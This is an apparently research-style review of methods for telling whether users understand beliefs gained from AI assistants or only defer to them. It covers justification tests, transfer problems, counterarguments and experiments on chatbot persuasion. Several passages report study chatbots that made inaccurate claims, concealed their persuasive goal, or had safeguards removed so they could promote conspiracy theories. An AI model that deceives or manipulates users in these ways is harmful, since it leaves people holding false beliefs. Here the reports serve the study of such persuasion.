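# Measuring whether users can reconstruct and defend beliefs acquired from AI

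## What separates understanding a belief from taking it on trust

People form beliefs when they talk to AI systems, such as that a rash is harmless or that a conspiracy theory is false. Researchers usually measure these changes in belief by asking people how sure they are of a claim before and after they talk to a chatbot. Measuring what else a person has learned is harder. Some users can afterwards explain why the claim is true, apply the reasons to a new problem and answer an objection, while others can only repeat the claim.

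Deference means holding a belief because a source said so, without grasping the reasons for it. Understanding means being able to explain why a belief is true, use the reasons in similar cases, and see what would count against it. Many beliefs fall in between, since a person can follow most of an argument and take one step on trust. Four tests help tell deference from understanding: asking for the user's own justification, setting a new problem, presenting counterarguments, and testing again after a delay, without the assistant.

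### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose a user tests positive in a screening for a rare disease and asks an assistant what the result means. The assistant answers that the result is probably false. This is right, although it sounds wrong because the test catches nine cases in ten. The figures that Gigerenzer (2011) uses in *What are natural frequencies?* to teach doctors about breast cancer screening show why. One per cent of the people screened have the disease (the prevalence). The test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it (the sensitivity) and for 9% of those who do not (the false-positive rate).

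Now take 1,000 people. Ten are ill, and nine of them test positive. The other 990 are healthy, but 9% of 990 is about 89, so about 89 healthy people test positive too. That makes 98 positive results, of which nine are true, and 9/98 is about 9%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

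The belief holds because healthy people vastly outnumber ill ones, so a small share of the healthy is a bigger group than a large share of the ill. The same reason determines when the belief stops being true. With this test, true and false positives are equally common when one person in 11 has the disease, and above that prevalence a positive result is more likely to be true than false. The assistant's answer may therefore be wrong for a user who already has symptoms, because illness is more common among people with symptoms than among everyone screened.

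### Why the size of a belief change is not enough

Two users might both start out thinking a positive result is 90% likely to be true and end up thinking it is 10% likely. One followed the count of 1,000 people, while the other took the assistant's word for it. A before-and-after measure would give both the same score, a fall of 80 points.

Finer versions of the measure also fail to distinguish understanding from trust. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) sorted cases by whether and how the participant's position changed after the AI responded. In 21.0% of cases people switched to the AI's side, in 28.7% they already agreed and grew surer, in 22.1% they did not move, and in 19.3% they moved away from the AI's position. These categories record direction and certainty but not reasons, so a person who switched because of a good argument is counted with one who switched because the AI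 sounded confident.

A larger shift in opinion also doesn't show that the user has better grounds for the new belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimated that a chatbot set up for maximum persuasion would move political opinions by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

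A person can find evidence impressive without being able to say how it bears on the claim, so crediting facts for a change of belief does not show that the person understood them. When participants in *Just the Facts* (2026) came to believe less in a conspiracy theory, they most often credited the new facts or evidence from the AI, along with its clear and logical argument. Some participants in the same study whose belief did not fall said that they already agreed with the AI, when it had argued against them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people can give up false beliefs after talking to an AI without gaining any lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

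Education researchers face the same problem with schoolwork. In *Agentivism*, Yan and Gašević (2026) argue that a good essay or a correct answer no longer shows that a student has learned anything, because the AI may have done the part that used to require learning. They instead judge learning by what the student can later explain, adapt or apply with less support or none. This criterion also works well for beliefs, but it doesn't specify what a tester should ask for.

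### Hills's abilities, and the test for each

The philosopher Alison Hills has given the most usable answer. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, reproduces Hills's list from a 2016 paper. A person who understands why a claim is true believes the claim, believes the right reason for it, and can in suitable circumstances:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is true
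- explain why it is true in their own words
- draw the claim as a conclusion from the reason
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason
- supply the right reason when given the claim
- supply the right reason when given a similar claim

Morita gives the example of Alice, a chemistry student who lacks these abilities. Alice reads in a reliable textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar (one end carries a slight negative charge and the other a slight positive one) because it is shaped like a pyramid. She has good grounds for trusting the book, so she knows that the shape causes the polarity. She can judge textbooks, but if told that the water molecule is bent, she may be unable to work out that water is polar too. The user who trusts the assistant about the screening test is in the same position.

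A justification test measures two of the abilities, explaining in one's own words and supplying the reason for a given claim. The tester asks the user to explain, without help, why a positive result is probably false. "Because the disease is rare" is part of the reason. A complete answer adds that the many healthy people produce more false positives than the few ill people produce true positives.

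A user's ability to draw the claim from its reason is harder to test directly. If the tester gives the user the three original percentages and asks for the conclusion, the user can just remember what the assistant said. The tester has to change the case, as Hills's items about similar conclusions and similar claims require. This makes it a transfer problem, a new problem that the user can solve from the reasons but not by remembering the belief. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, taught medical students to interpret medical tests and then asked them, among other things, how likely it was that a poisonous mushroom was red. The arithmetic is the same, but the students could not get the answer from anything they had memorised about diseases.

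Following another person's explanation is the easiest ability on the list to fake, because users can say they follow when they do not. Disagreement is a better test. To weigh an objection, the user has to follow it and judge whether it bears on the reasons for the belief. "You already have symptoms" is a sound objection to the assistant's answer and should lower the user's confidence in it. "But the test catches 90% of cases" is unsound, because the calculation already includes that figure. Hills does not list dealing with objections as a separate ability, but a person who can reason from similar cases to similar conclusions should notice when a changed fact no longer supports the old conclusion.

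The list also doesn't specify when a person must show these abilities or whether they can have help. But it describes what a person can do, and a user who can explain the result only with the chat window open is relying on the AI for part of that ability. This is a reason to test users without assistance some days or weeks later.

### Sliwa's reply

Paulina Sliwa (2017) argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that understanding why something is so is just knowing enough about why it is so. She and Hills disagree about one of Hills's examples. Mary, who has thought a lot about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her, but cannot say whether the argument applies to fish, or to animals kept in better conditions. Hills concludes that Mary grasps the reason while Eleanor merely accepts it. Sliwa thinks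 Mary just knows more, because she knows how farm animals live and die, while Eleanor knows only that something about modern farming is cruel.

"More" here means that Mary can tell apart, and rule out, more of the ways things might have been, not that she has memorised more sentences. *Understanding and Knowing* (Sliwa, 2014), an earlier draft, applies the idea to a non-moral case. A father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The father can now rule out arson and a forgotten candle, and may go on to wonder whether a cable had frayed. The boy barely knows what wiring is, so he can rule out much less and learns something different from the same explanation.

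The dispute matters little for designing tests, because both philosophers expect the same people to fail the same tasks. Eleanor cannot answer the question about fish on either account. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports considerable agreement among epistemologists that understanding why involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. They disagree about what sort of abilities these are. If Sliwa is right, testers can keep the same tasks but need to interpret the scores differently.

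Scores would then measure how much someone understands, with no natural line between those who understand and those who do not. Sliwa holds that how much is enough depends on the setting. On this view, a layperson can claim to understand why smoking causes lung cancer at a dinner party, but not so easily at a convention of lung specialists. So a tester has to choose the pass mark in advance and say whom it suits, since a patient with a positive result needs to understand less than a gynaecologist does.

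Sliwa's account also makes prior knowledge a serious problem for testers. If what people learn from an explanation depends on what they already knew, a high score after a conversation may have little to do with the assistant, so the tester needs a comparison group who got their information elsewhere or got none. But Sliwa allows that being told enough can sometimes produce understanding, so a user who took every step of the argument from the assistant could still end up understanding it.

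The largest disagreement is over people who cannot put their reasons into words. Hills takes the ability to explain to be necessary for understanding, at least in ethics. Sliwa disagrees, pointing out that before the word "stalking" was in common use, a victim could know quite well how someone was wronging her and still be unable to convey it fully. If that is right, failing a justification test is evidence, but not proof, that a user lacks understanding, and a tester should check the result against a problem the user can answer with a number or a choice. This check seems safer whichever view is right, because passing the test can also mislead, as people have given fluent reasons for choices they never made.

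Morita, who denies that understanding reduces to knowledge, points out that some what-if questions are too easy to test understanding. A child who has pushed a toy car can say that it would have stayed put if she hadn't pushed it. Her answer shows that she has the idea of a cause, which she needed before she could know what moved the car. Similarly, a user who has taken everything on trust will correctly answer "Would there be true positives if nobody had the disease?"

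Explaining a fact is also different from seeing what to do about it. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) describes a selfish nutritionist who can explain in detail how undercooked chicken made his partner ill but does not see her illness as a reason to look after her. A patient might also explain the nine true positives and the 89 false ones perfectly but skip the follow-up test that would settle the matter. The four tests are not designed to detect this failure.

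### When deference is reasonable

Deference can still be reasonable. People rely on doctors, lawyers and auditors without following most of their reasoning. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the usual defence, the track-record argument. If a source is reliably right more often than you are, adopting its answer gives you the best chance of a true belief, and mixing in your own weaker judgement will on average make you less accurate. The screening example supports this argument. When Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists the question at the start of a training session, 60% said that a woman with a positive result had an 80% to 90% chance of having cancer, and another 19% said 1%. A patient who believed the assistant would have been closer to the truth than most of these doctors.

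Lange thinks users should treat an AI's answer as one weighty reason among others, not as a replacement for all their own reasons. AI systems rarely show hesitation or other signs that they may be wrong, and a good record can make them look infallible. On Lange's view, users should defer by default but hold back if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system probably did not consider.

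Understanding a belief is worthwhile because it helps people recognise when evidence has been overlooked. The user with symptoms has such evidence, but will realise that the symptoms matter only if they see that the answer depends on how common the disease is. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who took an AI's advice without examining it made worse decisions than people who kept thinking about the reasons for it.

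A failed test is a reason to think that the user holds the belief on trust. Whether that is a fault depends on how reliable the source is and how much the answer matters. It is not necessarily a fault in the system either, because an assistant does its job when it gives a correct short answer to someone who wanted one.

The tests have different blind spots, which is the main reason for using more than one.

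| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Justification test | Whether the user can state the reasons without help | Understanding that the user cannot put into words; reasons that the user has memorised or made up afterwards |
| Transfer problem | Whether the user can apply the reasons where repeating the belief is no use | Whether the user already had the skill before the conversation; whether a wrong answer is only a slip in arithmetic |
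| Sound and unsound counterarguments | Whether the user's confidence falls for good objections more than for bad ones | Whether the user could give the reasons unprompted; whether the user judged an objection by how expert it sounded |
| Unassisted test after a delay | What the user keeps of the belief, and separately of its reasons, without the assistant | Whether a user who fails once understood and has since forgotten; whether a user who passes learned the reasons elsewhere in the meantime |

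## Finding out whether the reasons or the source produced the belief

Before testing whether a user understands a belief, a tester has to establish that it came from the AI. The user with the positive screening result, for example, may have learned about false positives at school. If the belief did come from the AI, the tester still needs to know whether the count of 1,000 people persuaded the user, or just hearing "probably false" from an assistant that sounded knowledgeable. Experiments can separate these causes by changing one part of the exchange for some users and comparing their average change in belief with that of the other users.

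### Measuring the belief beforehand

Before the conversation in *Just the Facts*, participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and their evidence for it. A language model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants answered three attitude questions and then explained their attitude in a text box. The written explanation is worth copying because it shows which reasons a user already had and so did not learn from the assistant, such as the disease being rare.

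Asking people about a belief can also change it. Writing out the evidence for a theory might expose gaps in it, so one group in *Just the Facts* rated their belief before writing about their evidence instead of after. Their belief fell by 10.3 points during the study, compared with 10.9 points in the usual order, so the order seems to have mattered little. Tests of understanding are probably more likely to change what they measure, because a user who has just failed to explain a screening result knows what to look for in the conversation. A tester can check for this by giving the pretest to a random half of the users.

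A rating can also hide that a user has no belief yet. The midpoint of the 0–100 scale stood for "uncertain", which fits both someone who has weighed the evidence and someone who has never thought about it. Offering "I don't know" as a separate answer avoids this.

### Choosing a comparison group

Belief ratings can fall even when the AI has no effect. If experimenters recruit only firm believers, some will be unusually confident that day, and those people tend to give lower ratings the second time. To measure this drift, experimenters need to assign some participants at random to a comparison group, so that the groups differ on average only in what happens to them next.

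The conclusions a tester can draw depend on what the comparison group receives. The second study in *Just the Facts*, with 903 participants, compared the full conversation with two alternatives. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who had the full conversation, by 11.8 points among people who read a single message from the AI about their theory, and by 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Comparing the full conversation with the unrelated chat shows that the AI's arguments lowered belief by about 13 points, beyond any effect of time passing or using a chatbot. Most of this effect occurred with the single message, without a conversation. But the AI had tailored that message to the participant's theory, so we can't infer what a general leaflet would do. A tester who wants to know whether the assistant does better than existing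 material should give the comparison group that material, such as the clinic's own page on screening.

Ordinary web search is the most informative comparison for studying influence in everyday life, because many people who don't ask an AI will look the question up. If searchers end up with the same belief and equally good reasons, the AI has changed where people get their information but not what they understand. This comparison is harder to interpret than the others because searchers choose their own pages, and a difference could come from the facts they found or from the effort of finding them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, expect search to be safer because it can turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot gives one decisive answer, but they did not test this. They also cite earlier work in which searching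 the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, so searchers may have false confidence too. None of the experiments described below had a search group.

Randomly assigning users to an assistant doesn't randomise what it tells them, because users help shape their conversations. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot instructed to be rude. A therapist soon calms the conversation down, while an internet troll assigned to the same chatbot trades insults with it. In the screening case, a curious user asks "why?" and gets the count of 1,000 people, while another says thanks and leaves. If the curious user later explains the result better, either the count or the curiosity could be responsible. To measure the effect of the count, a tester therefore has to instruct the assistant to give it to a randomly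 chosen group of users and withhold it from the rest.

Dropout can also make the groups differ. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47.5% of those who expected to talk to an expert dropped out, compared with 42.7% of those who expected an AI. The result held when the researchers repeated their analysis assuming that no one who dropped out had changed their mind. A tester who deliberately analyses only the users who changed their minds creates a similar problem.

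### Changing the label and keeping the arguments

A tester can find out whether people defer to AI in particular by changing only who they think is answering them. The tester tells some users that an AI will answer them and others that a doctor will, but the same model with the same instructions writes to both groups. Afterwards the tester compares how far each group's beliefs moved and asks people whom they thought they were talking to. If people defer to the source, their beliefs should move further under whichever label they trust more, whereas the label should make little difference if they are responding to the reasons.

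Boissin and colleagues ran this experiment with 955 people. Just over half named a conspiracy theory they believed, and the rest named another belief they held that experts reject. Each had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief using facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert", and separately varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference.

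In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, 21% correctly suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. A more serious problem is that people may defer to AI systems and experts alike. A patient who would take either a doctor's or a chatbot's word about a screening test would change their mind equally under both labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence against people deferring especially to AI, but much weaker evidence that they followed the arguments.

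A later experiment did find that the supposed source made a difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 British and American adults with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with each of them against a conspiracy theory they held. Belief fell by 7.1 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 5.9 points more when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. None of these is a medical authority, so deference to expertise is an unlikely explanation. Participants rated the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral tended to change their minds more.

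Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots and are especially wary of them on health. Their procedure may also have contributed, because they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have left more trusting people in the human-label group than in the AI group. The people who remained had similar starting beliefs, ages and education to those excluded, but the researchers did not measure how trusting people were. Boissin and colleagues kept people with such doubts in their main analysis.

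### Telling people what the chatbot is for

A label can describe the source's purpose as well as its identity. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with the same chatbot, which argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 points with the label alone and by 6.3 points with the label and instructions. Disclosing the chatbot's intent therefore cut persuasion by about 7 points, or roughly half, compared with the label alone.

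The AI label could hardly have had an effect, since 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Participants did learn something new from the instructions. With the chatbot unchanged, about half of its effect depended on people not knowing what it was meant to do.

This doesn't mean that people had been deferring blindly, because a persuader selects facts that suit its case, and learning that a source is a persuader is a good reason to give its facts less weight. Participants who had seen the instructions also reported arguing back more in their heads, as we would want someone evaluating a one-sided case to do. The notice revealed the chatbot's purpose, method and concealment at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026)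 separated some of these factors by randomly giving people no warning, a general warning, or the general warning together with the motives of the chatbot they were about to meet.

Distrust of an AI also only partly reduces how much it persuades people. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who got no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who first read a strong warning that the model was biased against their party. The warned group was still engaging with the model, since they wrote longer and more argumentative messages.

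### Removing the evidence and keeping the persuasion

The tester can also keep the source and take away its reasons. In the screening case, the assistant would still tell users, as convincingly as it could, that the result is probably false, but without giving the prevalence, the error rates or the count of 1,000 people. Users who defer to the assistant should change their minds about as much as before, because they still get its verdict, while users who respond to reasons should change their minds much less.

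The first study in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 participants, included this test. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 10.9 points after the ordinary conversation, but by only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. In that version, the AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. For a conspiracy theory about 9/11, for example, it might ask the participant to think of the victims and first responders. The AI's verdict and emotional appeals therefore accounted for at most about a third of the usual effect.

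The evidence-free version differed from the others in more than its length. When the AI was told to be brief, it wrote about half as many words as usual, and belief still fell by 13.8 points. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference either, and belief fell by 9.1 points. This seems to clash with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, but this experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points, so it might have missed a moderate effect. Its warning was also milder than theirs, because participants did not see the chatbot's instructions.

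Deference seems to play some part even here. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that belief fell about 2 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But the conversation still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with well below average trust.

Evidence can impress people who do not follow it, and it can also be false, so this does not show that people weigh evidence well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the evidence is bad. In its first experiment, 1,092 people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. Over a quarter of the AI's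 checkable claims for the theories were plainly false, as were about nine in ten of the theories.

Participants had therefore responded to material that looked like evidence, whether or not it was good. When Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, but debunked them about as well as before. The improvement came from the AI's better evidence, not from greater skill in its users. In the first experiment, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. People may have recognised the better evidence, or they may have agreed with whatever they had heard last.

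### Making the advice right or wrong at random

To see whether people can tell good reasons from bad ones, the tester has to vary whether the AI is right. The tester picks questions with known answers and randomly selects whether the assistant answers each one correctly or incorrectly, with equal confidence and an explanation either way. For an invented patient, for example, the assistant would sometimes say that a positive test result is 90% likely to be true. The tester then records how often users adopt each kind of answer, and how often they are right compared with people who have no assistant. Users who simply defer should adopt right and wrong answers equally often, while users who examine the reasons should adopt only the right ones.

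Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first study, 359 people solved seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short rationale. When they consulted it, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The 13-point gap is larger than pure deference would produce, but very small for puzzles that people can check with simple arithmetic.

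The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much people deferred. People working without the chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some who "followed" the tempting answer would have given it anyway. The figure also excludes the nearly half of trials in which participants chose not to open the chat. Accuracy across all trials is a fairer measure.

| Condition | Share of puzzles answered correctly |
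|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, correct advice | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, wrong advice | 31.5% |

Wrong advice lowered people's scores by about 14 points, even though they often ignored the chatbot. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its advice was wrong.

Many participants could have caught more errors. In Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, one group earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, which general suspicion of the chatbot would not explain. So a user who adopts a bad answer may have been able to evaluate it but not tried.

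Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people would admit ignorance when they could consult an AI whose advice was always wrong. The six questions concerned small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and a randomly chosen group could also click to see the AI's answer. In one of the five experiments, with 310 people, participants said "I don't know" or something equivalent 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time with it available. In another, with no money at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, so people must have given up some answers they would have got right on their own. Small payments for accuracy, with equal penalties for errors, still left the rate of "I don't know" far below the rate without the AI.

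This is very pure deference, because there is no reasoning to follow about a film detail. A person either remembers the colour of a uniform or takes someone's word for it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how these people would have responded to an argument. Since the advice was never right, it also can't measure how well they tell good advice from bad. It does show that an AI can give a confident belief to someone who would otherwise have had none.

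### Why the results seem to conflict

Conspiracy believers changed their minds mainly when the AI gave them evidence, but puzzle solvers who used a chatbot accepted four in five of its wrong answers. The difference is partly due to the tasks. The conspiracy believers already had a position and evidence for it, so they could easily dismiss an AI that only told them they were wrong. The puzzle solvers had no position to give up, and accepting an answer was quicker than working one out.

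The experiments also differ in what they count as responding to reasons. The wrong answers to the puzzles came with explanations, so people who accepted them may also have been responding to reasons, though bad ones. Removing the evidence shows that people want something that looks like evidence before they abandon a belief, but not that they can judge its quality. The results of Costello and colleagues suggest that they often can't.

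A belief can also rest on both reasons and trust in the source. A user can follow the count of 1,000 people and still have only the assistant's word that the false-positive rate is 9%. Anyone who learns that the assistant is trying to sell a treatment should doubt the 9%, however well they understand the arithmetic. This is how persuasion can depend heavily on evidence and still fall by half when people learn the source's motive. A tester should distinguish between trusting the assistant for the facts, which nearly everybody has to do, and trusting it for the step from the facts to the conclusion.

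### Being convinced and being able to explain

Even a user who was convinced by good evidence may be unable to reproduce it. In all of these experiments the main outcome was a rating or a short answer, neither of which requires the user to state a reason. During the conversation the AI finds the relevant facts, orders them and points out how they bear on the claim, while the user only has to recognise a good argument on the screen. Boissin and colleagues similarly credit the AI with taking over the mental work of debunking. Recalling the argument without prompts the following week is much harder.

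The new belief may also outlast the reasons for it. *Just the Facts* cites an earlier experiment in which the fall in conspiracy belief lasted at least two months, but a person can keep giving the conspiracy a low rating after forgetting every fact that led to it.

Group averages also don't show who understood. Even if the count of 1,000 people changes beliefs much more than the verdict alone does, some of the people who saw the count will have noticed only that the assistant had numbers. To find out who followed the arithmetic, the tester has to ask each of them why the result is probably false.

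## Asking users to justify the belief in their own words

When a tester asks a user why the positive result is probably false, the value of the answer depends on whether the user can still see the chat and how the question is worded. A user who can see the chat can copy the reasons from it, and a user who is asked "Why do you think so?" can truthfully reply that the assistant told them.

### Wording and order

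An experiment on office work contains a good model for the question. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from an imaginary boss, and randomly assigned 562 of them an AI assistant. In one version, the boss of a burger delivery business wanted to know why its North branch was getting poor ratings. The attached figures suggested that the problem was in the kitchen. Orders took 29 minutes to prepare at the North branch, compared with 18 minutes at the South branch, and the North branch's two grill cooks had worked there for two weeks on average.

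After sending their reply, participants lost access to the assistant and read a short scene set a week later. The boss had been ill, had not read the email and was about to go into a meeting. He or she asked participants to "briefly tell me why" the branch was getting low ratings. Answers were scored from 0 to 2 points.

This wording works well because the listener knows nothing yet, so "as I said in my email" would explain nothing to them. It is also about the ratings, not how the participant came to a view. But a participant who remembered only the assistant's diagnosis that the cooks were new could score well without knowing what in the figures supported it, so a tester should also ask "How can you tell?" For the screening result, the question might be: "A friend with no symptoms has just had the same positive result and has not seen your chat. Explain to them why it is probably false."

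People can also interpret a question differently than the tester intended. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker, and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. "Why do you believe this?" is similarly ambiguous because it can refer to the source of the belief or to the reasons it is true. The tester needs both answers and should ask for them separately.

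Hiding the transcript matters because users may otherwise consult it while answering. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, built a chatbot that ended its explanations with the request "Explain what you understood from my response". One participant described scrolling up to look at the actual answer. Others thought the request was part of the chatbot's text and were unsure whether they had to reply, so the question should be on a separate page. Even then, people can open another chatbot. Cruces and colleagues recorded who left the page during the main task, saved everyone's draft each minute, and estimated that 13% of the group not given an assistant had used AI anyway.

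A reasonable order for the whole test is:

1. Close the conversation and hide the transcript.
2. Ask what the user now believes and how sure they are, with "I don't know" as an option. Do not remind them of what they said earlier.
3. Ask how well they think they understand the reasons.
4. Ask for the explanation, in an empty box, without mentioning any of the assistant's figures.
5. Ask the follow-up questions, and score the first answer separately from the later ones.
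6. Move on to new problems and counterarguments only after that, because both can give the reasons away.

### Why a feeling of understanding is no substitute

Psychologists have known for over twenty years that people overrate their own understanding, so stopping at the third step and letting users rate themselves would save a lot of work but produce inflated ratings. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure of Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who discovered what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and had them rate how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves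 again.

People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain than afterwards. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Understanding the screening result is more like understanding a zip than knowing a capital city, because the user has to see how several parts produce the outcome. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make the illusion worse, since people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

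Eleftheriou and colleagues found a similar gap with chatbots. They randomly assigned 85 participants, most of them students, to one of four versions of their system, Deep3. One was a standard chatbot that answered questions. Another asked users to explain its answers back, a third raised counterarguments and likely misconceptions, and a fourth gave hints but withheld the solution. Everyone spent a few minutes learning an academic concept and tried to solve a puzzle about coins on a balance scale, in either order. After each task they rated their understanding out of 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked against a fixed scheme.

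| Version | Felt understanding of the concept (out of 5) | Mark on the concept (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 4.65 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot that asked users to explain back | 4.32 | 2.36 |

Users of the standard chatbot had the lowest marks in the study on both tasks, averaging 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. Yet the ratings alone would have suggested that they understood the concept better than the users who had to explain it back. This reversal between ratings and marks is tentative, because marks on the concept did not differ reliably across the four versions. Marks on the puzzle did differ reliably, and users who got hints scored far above those with the standard chatbot.

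The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and had no buttons for summaries or quizzes, so the study cannot show that explaining back was what helped. The researchers did not test anyone beforehand either, so low marks don't necessarily mean that people learned little. These limitations hardly affect the choice of a measure, because people gave themselves almost full marks for understanding a concept on which they earned less than two-thirds of the points.

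It is still worth asking users to rate their understanding before and after they write the explanation, because a drop in the rating shows that they noticed a gap. Users who write one vague sentence and still claim full understanding have missed the gap, and may be more likely than those who noticed it to pass a bad explanation on to others.

### What people could say after the assistant had gone

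Among participants with less education, those given access to the assistant, whether or not they used it, scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on the unassisted follow-up than those without access. The whole difference came from the open question about the absent boss. Two simpler multiple-choice questions, one about a graph and one about a fact in the report, showed no effect of the assistant. Participants with more education also scored slightly higher with access, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

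These averages combine people with very different results. Cruces and colleagues divided the people who had the assistant by how much of the task they asked it to help with and how long they worked. Among those who asked for a lot of help, quick and slow workers sent the boss equally good emails. When they no longer had the assistant, the slow workers scored 0.73 standard deviations above a comparison group who had spent little time and asked for little help, while the quick workers scored only 0.07 above it. The quick workers had probably seen the correct diagnosis, since the assistant had helped them write a good email about it, but they could say little more about the problem than the comparison group.

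Participants set their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious or interested to begin with. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, which makes it less likely that those differences explain it. Whatever caused the gap, a tester could not have told the two groups apart from their emails.

### Vague and echoed reasons

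Asking people to write a justification does not guarantee that they give a reason. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were sound, and the other four contained deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a random half also had to briefly justify each decision in writing.

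Students who had to write a reason for their decisions accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. Both groups accepted sound suggestions about equally often. Writing a reason took extra time and may have made students suspect that something was wrong with the suggestions, so we can't say which part of the requirement helped. Because asking for reasons evidently changes what people accept, a tester who wants to measure an assistant's ordinary influence should wait until the conversation is over to ask for them.

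The justifications were often poor. The most common justification for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding". Other users applied a rule of thumb ("extra evidence always nice") without considering whether this particular evidence belonged in the proposal. Others repeated the AI's claim that the new structure would improve flow or readability.

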